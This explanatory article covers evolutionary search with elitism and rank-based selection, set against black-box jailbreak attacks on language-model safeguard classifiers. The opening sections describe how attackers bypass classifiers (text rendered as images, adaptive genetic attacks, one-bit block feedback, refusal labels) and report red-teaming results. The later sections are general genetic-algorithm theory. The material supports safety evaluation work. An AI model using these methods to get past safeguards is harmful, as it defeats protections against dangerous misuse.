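# Evolutionary search with elitism and rank-based selection in black-box attacks on language-model safeguards

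## Safeguard classifiers and what an outside attacker can observe

Evolutionary search methods solve problems by making small random changes to a set of possible solutions, scoring the results and keeping the better ones. Researchers use them to test the safeguards of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The program varies the text it sends to the system and keeps the variants that do best against the safeguards. An input that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. The test is usually a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only what the system returns and has no access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. How far the search gets depends heavily on what the system returns, which depends on how the developer built the safeguards.

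### Two layers of protection

Developers train the main model to refuse harmful requests. Many also add safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts (input classifiers) or answers (output classifiers) for harmful content. When a classifier flags an interaction, the system blocks it, and the user gets a fixed notice or a cut-off reply.

Because these are different models with different inputs, an attack may get past one and not the other. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *0%, 45%, or 99%* by sending 100 harmful requests as text, then as pictures of the same words, with no disguise. WildGuard, a classifier that reads only text, flagged all 100 text requests and none of the pictures. Llama Guard 3, also text-only, flagged 81 of the text requests and none of the pictures, while a classifier that reads both text and images flagged 99 in each format.

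When a classifier missed a harmful request, the outcome depended on the model behind it. One model refused most of the requests itself, so few attacks succeeded even without a classifier. Another, Pixtral-12B, answered 60% of the picture requests without a classifier, and 59% and 61% with the two text-only classifiers in place. The classifiers were contributing nothing, but this could be seen only with Pixtral-12B, and a total count of refusals would not reveal it because it combines those from the classifier and the model. Zhang and colleagues counted the two separately for disguised text requests and found that WildGuard produced 41–45% of the refusals and the main model produced the rest.

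In the opposite case, an attacker has stopped the main model from refusing but still has to get past a classifier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied this case in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026). Its testers used a basic jailbreak found by a person to overcome the main model's refusals, and aimed their automated search only at the classifier. They describe jailbreaking the main model as much the easier part.

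### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The developers start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content the system should permit and forbid. A language model without refusal training writes example prompts and answers for every category. Software then generates variations by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the developers train the classifiers on the result. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained without examples of harmless chemistry homework will tend to block it.

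The input classifier judges the prompt as a whole. The output classifier runs while the answer is being generated. At each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once that estimate passes a threshold. An outside user can see only whether the answer stopped, not the estimates.

Anthropic aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work on many different harmful requests. An untrained person attempting a long technical process needs reliable answers at every step and cannot check them, so an attack that works on one question in ten is of limited use. To see what each layer added, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their human testing. Against a model with no safety training, 16% of the attacks succeeded. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier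 reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is oddly low, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, so the drop from 14% to 2% is more informative than any of the individual rates.

The version that the human testers faced refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a later version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, that version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that replaces the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with its prompt.

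### The human tests of 2025

Two rounds of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, preceded the automated attacks. For the first, closed round, Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The usual summary, "over 3,000 hours", comes from the lower end of that interval. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's.

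The software developer Simon Willison objected that the bar was too high, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would already show a worrying gap. The paper does include such cases. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half the detail of an unprotected model, but none had more than five when graders required the full detail. Whether this counts as a gap depends on the threat being considered, and Anthropic had chosen to focus on misuse that involves a long technical process.

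Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which participants tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, because the person who found the second had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. The four winners shared $55,000.

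Those totals come to about 80 chats an hour, or nearly 900 per participant. The participant count of 339 may leave some people out, because Anthropic's chart shows the same number of users passing the first question. This suggests that the count includes only those who got that far. If so, four in 339 overstates the success rate among everyone who tried.

The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader compared each answer with one from an unprotected model and told the participant whether it was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In ordinary operation, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered flags and updated the classifiers in response. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions (10% for the fourth question), but Anthropic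 estimated that a rerun would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes.

### Why defenders run automated attacks

People are inventive but slow, and expensive to hire in hundreds. A program can send far more queries (inputs to the system under attack), and a developer can run it again after every change. But if the program's attack is weak and fails, the developer may mistake a weak defence for a strong one.

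*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this error can be. It tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using an attack chosen and tuned for each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original evaluations had typically replayed a fixed list of old attack prompts or run a general-purpose attack program on a small computing budget. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that add markers or reminders to the model's prompt, attack success was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with a genetic algorithm that adapted to the defence.

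Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether a defence could be broken at all, so their figures do not show how much effort a real attacker would need. Their results still affect how to read Anthropic's reported 4.4%, because that evaluation used a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Some targeted classifiers specifically, but none were revised in response to the classifier's decisions. In 2026, UK AISI's automated search used such decisions to get past the classifier.

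Evaluators can also accidentally make a defence look stronger than it is. In one set-up that Zhang and colleagues tested, the attack disguised a harmful request, but the test software gave the classifier the undisguised original, which no classifier in real use would receive. WildGuard's share of the refusals rose to 99%. They traced the error to widely shared test code with only one field for the prompt, so even a careful researcher who reused the code could get the wrong result.

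### What comes back to the attacker

The most informative feedback is the gradient, which measures how the system's output would shift with a small change to each part of the input. An attacker can use it to choose which changes to make, but computing it requires the system's weights. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models unreliable even with the weights, because text changes in whole words or tokens and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

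An attacker without the weights may still receive scores, such as the probability that the system assigns to each possible output. A score doesn't show how to change an input to improve it, but it does show which of two inputs did better. Other systems return only the text of an answer. The attacker can still learn from that text, for example by having another model grade the difference between a partial answer and a flat refusal. But the text is mainly evidence about the main model, and the attacker often learns only whether the classifier flagged the input. UK AISI describes this one-bit feedback as typical for anyone attacking a classifier from outside.

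According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier stop on Claude 4 and later models is labelled "refusal" in a separate field, while a refusal by the main model arrives as ordinary text. An outside user can therefore tell which layer was responsible. This is not true of every system, and Zhang and colleagues treat the question of how an outsider can make this distinction in an unfamiliar system as a research problem.

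According to an earlier version of Anthropic's page, the label came with no further message. The current version adds a policy category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. That is more than one bit of information, but the category names only the subject of the request. It doesn't show how close the input came to passing, so it is little help in comparing two attempts at the same question.

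### Candidates, fitness, populations and generations

An evolutionary search needs a way to compare its attempts. Suppose a program has to find a hidden string of eight bits, 10110010. Each string it considers is a candidate. A candidate's fitness is the score the program uses to compare it with others, here the number of positions at which it matches the hidden string. The candidates the program holds at one time form the population, and each round of scoring and replacement produces a new generation.

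| Generation 1 | Fitness | Generation 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10011010 | 6 | 10011010 (kept) | 6 |
| 00110111 | 5 | 00110111 (kept) | 5 |
| 11100001 | 4 | 10111010 (copy of the top string, third bit changed) | 7 |
| 01001100 | 1 | 01110111 (copy of the second string, second bit changed) | 4 |

One of the two changes helped and the other hurt, but the best fitness in the population still rose from 6 to 7. In an attack on a safeguard, the candidate is all or part of an input, and the attacker has to construct the fitness from whatever the system returns.

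John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed genetic algorithms in the 1960s and set out their theory in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Mitchell 1995, *Genetic Algorithms*). He wanted both to understand adaptation in nature and to use it in computers. He emphasized crossover, in which two strings swap segments as chromosomes do. He saw random mutation mainly as a way to keep the strings in a population from all becoming alike, and Holland (1992), in *Genetic Algorithms*, suggests changing about one symbol in 10,000. The genetic algorithm of Nasr and colleagues relies instead on mutations that a language model proposes.

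The method suits black-box attacks because it doesn't need a gradient. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it needs only a fitness value for each candidate, and that it can handle objects such as prompts, which have no smooth in-between forms. But the fitness values have to differ between candidates. Take the candidate 10011010 from the table. Something like a gradient would show that its third and fifth bits are wrong. A score of 6 out of 8 would show how many bits are right, but not which ones. One-bit feedback would show only that the candidate is not the hidden string, and it would give the same result for 01001100, which has only one bit right.

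## Mutation and rank-based selection, step by step

### One generation of the search

Suppose the search for the hidden string 10110010 continues from the last table with three candidates: 10111010, 10011010 and 00110111. The program picks one at random as a parent and copies it, giving each of the eight bits a one-in-eight chance of flipping. It then scores the copy, called the child. It repeats this until it has three children, then sorts parents and children together by fitness and keeps the top three.

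| Candidate | Origin | Fitness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10111010 | parent | 7 | kept |
| 10010010 | child of 10011010, fifth bit changed | 7 | kept |
| 10011010 | parent | 6 | kept |
| 00110111 | parent | 5 | dropped |
| 11111011 | child of 10111010, second and eighth bits changed | 5 | dropped |
| 00010111 | child of 00110111, third bit changed | 4 | dropped |

The best fitness is still 7, but the population's average has risen from 6 to 6.7. The next generation starts from the three survivors. Sorting six strings takes almost no computation, so most of the time goes to scoring, which in a black-box attack requires at least one query per child.

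K candidates survive each generation, and the designer chooses both K and the number of children. In *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021), Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues analyse the version with one child per generation. The program picks a parent and copies it, flipping each of the n bits with probability 1/n. It then adds this child to the population and removes the worst candidate, breaking ties at random.

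Selection can enter this loop at two points, the choice of parents and the choice of survivors. In the example, parents were picked at random, and only the choice of survivors favoured better candidates. In traditional genetic algorithms, the children replace the entire population, however bad they are, so a good candidate has a lasting effect only if it becomes a parent. These algorithms therefore have to favour good parents, and Corus and colleagues note that if they do so too weakly, they need exponential time on any problem with a single best solution. When parents and children compete for survival, the best candidates stay in the population whether or not they reproduce, which is called elitism. Many current algorithms therefore pick parents uniformly at random.

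### Why mutation is local

Most children closely resemble their parents. If each of n bits flips with probability p, the chance of changing one particular set of k bits and nothing else is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). For 100 bits and p = 1/100, the chance of one particular single-bit change is 0.01 × 0.99^99, or about one in 270. For a particular pair of bits, it is about one in 27,000, and each additional bit makes the change 99 times less likely.

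About 37% of children are exact copies of the parent, 37% differ in one bit, 18% in two and 8% in three or more. Each exact copy wastes an evaluation. Corus and colleagues also consider a variant that avoids this waste by always flipping exactly one bit, but it cannot make two changes at once when both are needed.

Mutation in small steps works well when each step raises fitness. Suppose a candidate has two wrong bits and correcting either one raises its fitness. The program needs about 135 children on average to get a clean correction of one bit and another 270 to correct the other, or about 400 in all. If neither correction helps without the other, and selection discards children with only one, both corrections have to occur in the same child, which takes about 27,000 children. Goldberg and Deb (1991) similarly note in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*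 that when a population loses a good combination of bits, the wait for mutation to restore it grows exponentially with the number of bits in the combination.

Improvement also gets harder as the candidates get better. With 90 of 100 bits right, ten single-bit changes would help and 90 would hurt, so the only change is a helpful one in about 3.7% of children and a harmful one in 33%. With 99 bits right, the helpful share falls to 0.37%. At this stage, a mutation-only search produces mainly failures and depends on selection to remove them. Holland suggested a rate of one symbol in 10,000, at which 99% of the children of a 100-bit parent would be exact copies. That rate makes sense only because he relied mainly on crossover.

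The same reasoning applies less well to prompts, because changing a single word can have a large effect on fitness. When it does, the parent's score is a poorer guide to the child's.

### What crossover adds

Crossover can combine the strengths of two parents in one child. Of the two survivors with a fitness of 7, 10111010 has only its fifth bit wrong, and 10010010 has only its third bit wrong. Joining the first half of 10111010 to the second half of 10010010 gives 10110010, the hidden string. Joining the other two halves gives 10011010, which has both errors and a fitness of 6.

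Cutting these strings at two of the seven possible places produces the hidden string, and cutting at any of the other five returns the parents unchanged. Mutation could also produce the hidden string, but only by making one particular flip and no others, which happens in about 5% of the children of either parent.

The example is favourable because the two parents have different faults in separate places. Poladian (2010), in *Effect of parent selection and sibling rivalry on building-block assembly*, points out that every form of crossover can break up good combinations as well as form them. He tries to improve the odds by barring both the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked candidates from becoming parents. Goldberg and Deb warn that there will always be ways of writing down a problem that make the right pieces hard to cut and splice.

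Crossover also needs a varied population. Two identical parents can only produce copies of themselves, and if every candidate has a 0 at some position, exchanging segments can't put a 1 there. *The CHC Adaptive Search Algorithm* describes an algorithm that restores variety without mutating each child. It uses a highly disruptive crossover and, when the population becomes too uniform, replaces part of the population with random material.

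A search can omit crossover when it holds only one candidate, when its candidates are nearly alike, or when their parts make sense only together. The last condition often applies to prompts, since joining the first half of one paragraph to the second half of another may produce nonsense. The algorithms that Corus and colleagues analyse use only mutation, which also makes the effect of the selection rule easier to see.

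### Four selection rules

Fitness-proportional selection is the oldest of the common rules. Each candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its own fitness divided by the total fitness of the population:

share of candidate i = f(i) / [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n)]

A candidate with twice the average fitness therefore gets twice the average number of offspring. This is usually pictured as a roulette wheel on which the width of each candidate's slot is proportional to its fitness.

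Linear ranking first sorts the candidates and then hands out offspring by position, in equal steps from the top of the list to the bottom. With n candidates and rank 1 as the best,

share of rank i = (1/n) × [M − 2(M − 1)(i − 1)/(n − 1)]

M, which sets the selection pressure, is the expected number of offspring of the top candidate when the average is one. It can range from 1 to 2. At M = 1, all candidates are equally likely to be selected. At M = 2, the maximum, the worst candidate has no chance of being selected. A higher M would make its selection probability negative.

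In tournament selection, the program draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. It repeats this until it has enough parents. Larger tournaments favor high-ranked candidates more strongly. The best candidate wins every tournament it is drawn for, so in a population of five it wins 40% of tournaments between two different candidates and 60% of tournaments among three.

Truncation selection, the rule in the opening example, keeps the top K candidates and discards the rest. If the survivors then reproduce uniformly at random, each has a 1/K chance of being chosen as a given parent.

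The rules behave very differently when the scores are very uneven or very close. The table compares five candidates with uneven scores (0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90) to five with close scores (0.90 to 0.94). The last two columns apply to both sets.

| Rank | Lopsided score | Proportional share | Close score | Proportional share | Linear ranking, M = 2 | Truncation to the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
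| 1 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.94 | 20.4% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.93 | 20.2% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.92 | 20.0% | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.91 | 19.8% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.90 | 19.6% | 0% | 0% |

Proportional selection nearly eliminates four of the five candidates in one generation when scores are lopsided, and picks parents almost at random when scores are close. Linear ranking gives the best candidate a 40% chance of being selected as a parent in both cases.

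Tournaments between two different candidates give exactly the same shares as the linear-ranking column. Goldberg and Deb proved that tournaments of two and linear ranking are identical on average. Let P be the share of a large population that is at least as good as some chosen level. A tournament produces a parent below that level only if both draws fall below it, which has probability (1 − P)², so the share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − P)², or 2P − P². Linear ranking gives M×P − (M − 1)×P², which is the same expression when M = 2. Tournaments can also match linear ranking at smaller values of M if the better candidate wins only some of the time.

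Tournaments have a practical advantage over the other rules because they need only a judge that can pick the better of two candidates, not a numerical score for each. Goldberg and Deb also recommend them because separate processors can run them in parallel without sorting the whole population.

Small differences in pressure add up over the generations. Suppose a large population starts with equal numbers of five kinds of candidate and changes only by selection. With the close scores, Goldberg and Deb's equations give 61 generations for the best kind to become a majority under proportional selection. Under linear ranking at full pressure, it takes two, with the best kind's share rising from 20% to 36% and then to 59%. The first step reaches 36% instead of 40% because the best kind fills a whole range of ranks, and only the very top gets double the average. With the lopsided scores, the best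 kind reaches 90% in one generation under proportional selection, while its share under ranking grows exactly as before and reaches 97% in four.

Goldberg and Deb also calculated how long one best candidate takes to fill all but one place in a population. For 256 candidates with evenly spaced scores starting near zero, their formulas give about 1,400 generations under proportional selection and between 10 and 11 under full-pressure linear ranking. These figures indicate how long a run can go before mutation becomes the main source of new candidates. Goldberg and Deb caution that they are not the time needed to solve a problem, since selection by itself only copies existing candidates.

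### When only the order counts

Linear ranking, tournaments and truncation all use the order of the scores and ignore their size, so any change of scale that keeps the order leaves each candidate's share the same. Adding a constant to every score keeps the order, as does squaring the scores or taking their logarithms if they are all positive.

Proportional selection lacks this protection. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the candidates' shares, but adding 1 to each of the lopsided scores cuts the best candidate's share from 90% to 32%, and squaring the original scores raises it to 99.6%. Taking logarithms makes the scores negative, and the rule stops working. The candidates are the same in every case, so the search would treat them differently only because of an arbitrary choice of scoring scale.

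*An Empirical Comparison of Selection Methods in Evolutionary Algorithms* lists these scaling problems as a weakness of proportional selection and illustrates several ways to reduce them. One common correction is to subtract the lowest score from every score. This solves the problem for the close scores, giving shares of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, the same as full-pressure ranking. For the lopsided scores, it makes the problem slightly worse, raising the best candidate's share from 90% to 94%. The designer has to know what the scores will look like before choosing a correction, and those scores usually change during a run as poor candidates disappear and the survivors become more alike.

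Selecting by rank matters for attacks on safeguards because the scores are often crude. If another language model marks the answers from 1 to 10, for example, nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as that from 8 to 9, and a different grading model might spread its marks differently. Ranking requires only that better answers get higher marks, but it doesn't help when every candidate ties.

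Rank-based selection ignores the size of fitness differences, which can be useful information. Watchmaker's *Rank Selection*, a page of software documentation, explains that the selection probabilities are the same whether the best candidate is ten times fitter than the runner-up or 0.001% fitter. If the fitness scale is meaningful and one candidate really is more than 20 times better than the rest, giving it 90% of the offspring may be about right, and ranking hinders the search.

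A large gap also suggests that the difference is real. If each measurement had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the top two of the close scores, 0.94 and 0.93, would come out in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Ranking protects a search from a distorted scale, but it can amplify errors like this one, because at full pressure it gives 40% of the offspring to whichever candidate comes first. Proportional selection does less damage because it gives the two candidates nearly equal shares. With the lopsided scores, the same noise would almost never change which candidate ranks first.

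The program could measure each candidate several times and average the results, but the extra measurements are often not worth making. John Grefenstette and Michael Fitzpatrick tested this trade-off in *Genetic Search with Approximate Function Evaluations*, published in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (ed. Grefenstette, 1985). They used a genetic algorithm to minimize a simple function of three variables and added noise to its scores. In 50 runs at each noise level, the number of evaluations the algorithm needed rose approximately linearly with the noise, following the formula 1,244 + 2,268 times the noise's standard deviation.

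On that line, noise with a standard deviation of 1 calls for about 3,500 evaluations. Averaging four measurements per candidate halves the noise and reduces the evaluations to about 2,400, but requires about 9,500 measurements. If only the total number of measurements matters, one per candidate is best. The result comes from an easy function, and Grefenstette and Fitzpatrick did not claim that the numbers would carry over to others. But an attacker with a limited number of queries faces the same choice they studied, between measuring each candidate more precisely and testing more candidates.

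### The evidence for ranking

James Baker of Vanderbilt University introduced ranking to genetic algorithms in *Adaptive Selection Methods for Genetic Algorithms*, a paper in the same 1985 volume. He wanted to stop premature convergence, in which a population becomes uniform before it has found the best solution. One cause was what he called super individuals, candidates like the 0.90 in the lopsided example, whose offspring crowd out the rest of the population. The candidates lost this way may be worse overall but still contain pieces that the final solution needs.

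Baker tested this with a function that slopes gently over more than 99.5% of the search space and has a steep, high spike over the rest. The gentle slope leads the population away from the values it needs on the spike. Under proportional selection, the first candidate to land on the spike took over the population, and the values needed to climb higher were likely to disappear. Rank-based selection consistently avoided this loss of diversity.

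On a standard test function with several peaks, proportional selection had lost nearly half of its alleles after 2,000 evaluations, meaning that every candidate had the same value at nearly half of the positions. Ranking had lost none and had the best final result of the five methods he compared. On another function, with a narrow best region and several misleading peaks, ranking found that region in four out of five runs.

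Ranking also made the slowest early progress. On the function with several peaks, it took about 900 evaluations to produce a competitive result. Baker acknowledged that ranking prevents rapid convergence even when that would be welcome. His results are averages of only five runs, and he asked for tests on more functions before anyone drew firm conclusions.

Baker's version of ranking used weak selection pressure. He measured the share of the population that left any offspring and found that it should stay between 94% and 100%. Full-pressure ranking lowered it to about 75% in every generation, even when nothing was going wrong. He therefore set M to about 1.1, which in a population of five would give the best candidate 22% of the offspring instead of 40%. His experiments support using ranking to keep selection pressure low and steady, but not to apply strong pressure, which is much closer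 to what a search does when it keeps only its top few candidates.

Darrell Whitley advocated strong selection pressure in his 1989 paper on the Genitor algorithm, subtitled *Why Rank-Based Allocation of Reproductive Trials is Best*. Genitor picks parents by linear ranking, makes one child at a time and replaces the worst candidate with it. Goldberg and Deb found that this produces much stronger selection pressure than ordinary linear ranking. In the time Genitor takes to produce as many children as there are candidates, the best candidate's share of the population grows early on by a factor of between 2.7 and 7.4, depending on M. Ordinary linear ranking can at most double it.

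Removing the worst candidate every time is enough to produce the lower figure, 2.7, even when Genitor picks its parents entirely at random. Goldberg and Deb concluded that fast growth alone could explain Whitley's results. They expected larger tournaments, or even proportional selection with suitably stretched scores, to do as well if they produced the same growth, but they did not test this. If they are right, Genitor's success is weak evidence for ranking itself, because it doesn't separate the effect of using ranks from the effect of the amount of selection pressure. They also suspected that premature convergence was why Whitley had turned to very large populations, or several populations at once, for harder problems.

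In their subtitle, Corus and colleagues reverse Whitley's title and argue that *inverse* rank-based allocation is best. They study a function with two peaks at opposite ends of the search space, where the search must visit both to be sure of finding the better one. They prove that if the program chooses parents at random and removes the worst candidate each round, the population almost always ends up on one peak, and no population of practical size prevents this. One side takes over soon after the start, long before the search reaches either peak. If the program instead always picks the worst candidate as the parent, it finds both peaks efficiently, given a large enough population.

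An algorithm that always breeds from the worst candidate may spend every attempt on one that cannot improve. Corus and colleagues instead recommend small tournaments in which the loser reproduces. On standard test cases of two hard problems, one in logic and one in packing, these methods beat random choice of parents. Their argument applies to algorithms that already discard the worst candidate every round. Discarding it creates plenty of selection pressure, possibly too much, and favouring the best parents adds more.

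## Elitism: what it guarantees and what it costs

### A best score that never falls

Under elitism, the best measured score in the population never falls, because the best candidate keeps its place until something better displaces it.

Without elitism, children replace their parents, and the search can lose its best candidate. With an average of one flipped bit per child, 37% of children are exact copies of their parent. If the best candidate has one child, there is a 63% chance that no copy of it survives. If it has ten children, the chance drops to about 1%.

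Plus selection is elitist because parents compete with their children for places in the next generation. Comma selection discards every parent and keeps only the best children. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, 2020) reviews results that give a general threshold for comma selection. At the usual mutation rate, it needs more than about 2.7 children per survivor. With fewer, each survivor leaves less than one exact copy of itself on average, and the search takes exponential time on any problem with few best solutions.

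Carola Doerr and Johannes Lengler point out in *Introducing Elitist Black-Box Models* (2015) that researchers use "elitist" in several ways. Some call a search elitist if at least one of its best candidates survives. Doerr and Lengler's stricter definition requires the population to consist only of the best candidates found so far. Truncation selection over parents and children together meets the stricter definition, but it has a greater drawback because it leaves no room for weaker candidates.

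### Convergence and speed

In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, Rudolph (1994) asked whether a standard genetic algorithm would settle on the best solution if it ran forever. His algorithm used crossover, mutation and proportional selection, with no elitism. By his definition, it converges if the probability that the population contains the best solution tends to 1 as the number of generations grows.

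He proved that it does not. Any population can follow any other in a single generation, because each bit has some chance of flipping and some chance of staying the same during mutation, and selection may then leave the result unchanged. The probability of each population therefore settles at a fixed value above zero, wherever the search began. Some populations lack the best solution, so the probability of having it stays below 1, and the algorithm repeatedly finds and loses it.

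Rudolph then added a place that stores the best candidate found so far and takes no part in breeding. This version does converge, because every population is still reachable, so the search eventually finds the best solution, and nothing can displace it from storage. The proof doesn't cover the usual form of elitism, in which the best candidate also breeds. Rudolph noted that breeding from it changes how the search behaves, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. His later paper, *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces*, gives conditions under which searches with elitist selection converge.

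The convergence theorem does not show that elitism makes a search fast. Rudolph wrote that convergence is of no practical interest in a finite search space, because a program could list every solution. Random guessing also converges if the program stores its best guess. An algorithm could satisfy the theorem and still take longer than listing every solution, and there are about 10^30 strings of just 100 bits.

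### How one candidate takes over

Storing the best candidate takes almost no resources. Elitism causes problems when the best candidates also fill the population. Suppose a program with a population of 64 keeps the top half each generation and copies every survivor once. If nothing new appears, the number of copies of the best candidate doubles each generation, and they fill the population in six generations. If the program keeps only the top quarter and refills the population from that, they fill it in three.

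Mutation keeps the population from becoming perfectly uniform, but most candidates soon descend from one ancestor and differ from it in only a few bits. Crossover then produces little that is new, and mutation has to rediscover any useful values lost with the discarded candidates. The program still uses a full set of queries each generation, all in one small part of the search space.

Elitism does little harm on a problem with a single peak, because improving the best candidate is the right strategy there. It causes trouble when there are several peaks and the best candidate early in the run is near the wrong one.

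### Local optima

A local optimum is a candidate that scores higher than everything near it but is not the best overall. Suppose there are two hidden strings, 10110010 and its opposite, 01001101. A candidate's score is the number of positions at which it matches the nearer of the two, except that 10110010 scores 9 instead of 8. If a search has filled its population with 01001101, its best score is 8. Changing any one bit lowers the score to 7, so a strictly elitist search discards the child.

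The search still converges in Rudolph's sense, but it can escape only by flipping all eight bits in one child. At a flip probability of one in eight per bit, this happens about once in 16.8 million children, while trying every string would take at most 256 queries.

Doerr and Lengler studied problems like this one to find limits that apply to every elitist search. In their model, the algorithm stores only its current best candidates and their order. It must create each batch of children before scoring any of them, and it can't count its steps. It also can't restart, since a fresh random candidate usually scores too low to keep. The model counts only queries, so the algorithm may do any amount of computation between them.

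One of their problems generalizes the example to two hidden strings anywhere in the search space. For an elitist search that holds one candidate, the expected number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the strings. Yet nearly half of all runs can succeed in a number of queries that grows only slightly faster than the length. The average is high because a run that reaches the wrong peak has kept no information about where the other one is. Doerr and Lengler show that occasional random restarts, which their model forbids, bring the average down to the level of the fast runs.

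Restarts don't help with their second problem. The score rises toward a target string, but the best solution is at the end of a narrow path that starts from the target's opposite. Every string on the path except the last scores lower than every string off it, so an elitist search can't follow the path even after landing on it. For 100 bits, the path has 25 steps, and their lower bound for an elitist search with one candidate is about 10^23 queries. An algorithm that climbs to the target, jumps to its opposite and then accepts only the small improvements along the path needs a few thousand.

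That algorithm works because its designers knew about the path. The comparison shows how much elitism can hurt a search, but not that an ordinary search would do better without it. Most of these bounds apply only to searches that keep one candidate at a time.

### When accepting worse candidates helps

A search that accepts worse candidates can walk down from a local optimum into the surrounding fitness valley instead of jumping across it. This helps only if the search is then likely to continue to the other side of the valley.

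Benjamin Doerr tested the idea on jump functions, in which the score rises until a candidate is a few bits from the target and then drops, leaving a low-scoring ring around the target. With 100 bits and a gap of three, an elitist search at the edge of the ring has to flip three particular bits at once, which takes about 2.65 million children on average. A search that steps into the ring usually moves straight back out, because scores improve in that direction. Doerr proved that, for all reasonable settings, comma selection is at least as slow as plus selection on these functions, apart from minor terms. Comma selection keeps losing good candidates when it produces too few children, and behaves like plus selection when it produces enough. On jump functions, there is no useful range between the two, although researchers had hoped for one.

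The Cliff function has a more favourable shape. Its score drops once, two-thirds of the way to the target, and then rises again, so a search that accepts the drop can climb to the target. For strings of n bits, plus selection with one survivor almost always needs at least n^(n/4) queries, while comma selection needs at most about n^25. The gap is enormous for long strings, but at a realistic size the exponential advantage can disappear. At 100 bits, both expressions equal 10^50, ignoring constant factors.

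In *Escaping Local Optima with Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms*, Dang, Eremeev and Lehre (2021) proved that on a problem with a deceptive peak, an elitist search almost certainly takes exponential time, while a non-elitist search with tournaments of three takes polynomial time. Non-elitist searches also sometimes did better in experiments on set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible.

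Dang, Eremeev and Lehre extended the result to a class of problems in a second paper, *Non-elitist evolutionary algorithms excel in fitness landscapes with sparse deceptive regions* (2021). They make two main assumptions. The deceptive regions, whose candidates score at least as well as some that are further along the way to the goal, must be sparse, so that most mutations lead out of them. The valleys between must be dense, meaning that a candidate in a valley has many neighbours that are also in it. A route of short steps must also lead from every candidate to the best solution.

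Their explanation depends on how tournaments distribute offspring. In one example, tournaments have three entrants and each child has about 1.098 flipped bits on average. A single best candidate has three children on average, and a third of children are exact copies, so it just about replaces itself. If its copies make up 5% of the population, some tournaments include more than one of them, so they win 14.3% of tournaments instead of 15%. Their exact copies then fill only 4.8% of the next generation, and the group on the peak stays small. Candidates in the valley win less often, but if a quarter of their neighbours are also in the valley, more than 42% of their children stay there. A small valley group ranked just below that top 5% therefore grows by about 15% per generation.

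Comma selection gives every survivor the same expected number of children, so a group on the peak either dies out or grows at a steady rate until it has taken every surviving place. Dang and colleagues proved that comma selection, like elitism, takes exponential time on some problems in the class, so removing elitism is not enough if the selection rule still lets one group take over. They also tested five ways of breaking ties in favour of variety in an elitist algorithm, and the algorithm still failed with all five.

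The favourable result depends on careful tuning. The tournament example uses a mutation rate of 1.09812, just below the limit of about 1.09861 above which the best candidate would die out. For linear ranking at full pressure, the rate and the limit differ only in the sixth decimal place. Other settings may work too, but a search that mutates too much fails completely. Not every problem in the class is hard for elitism, since the class includes the simple task of matching one hidden string. Neither paper examined prompts, and we can't assume that the search space of prompts has sparse peaks and dense valleys.

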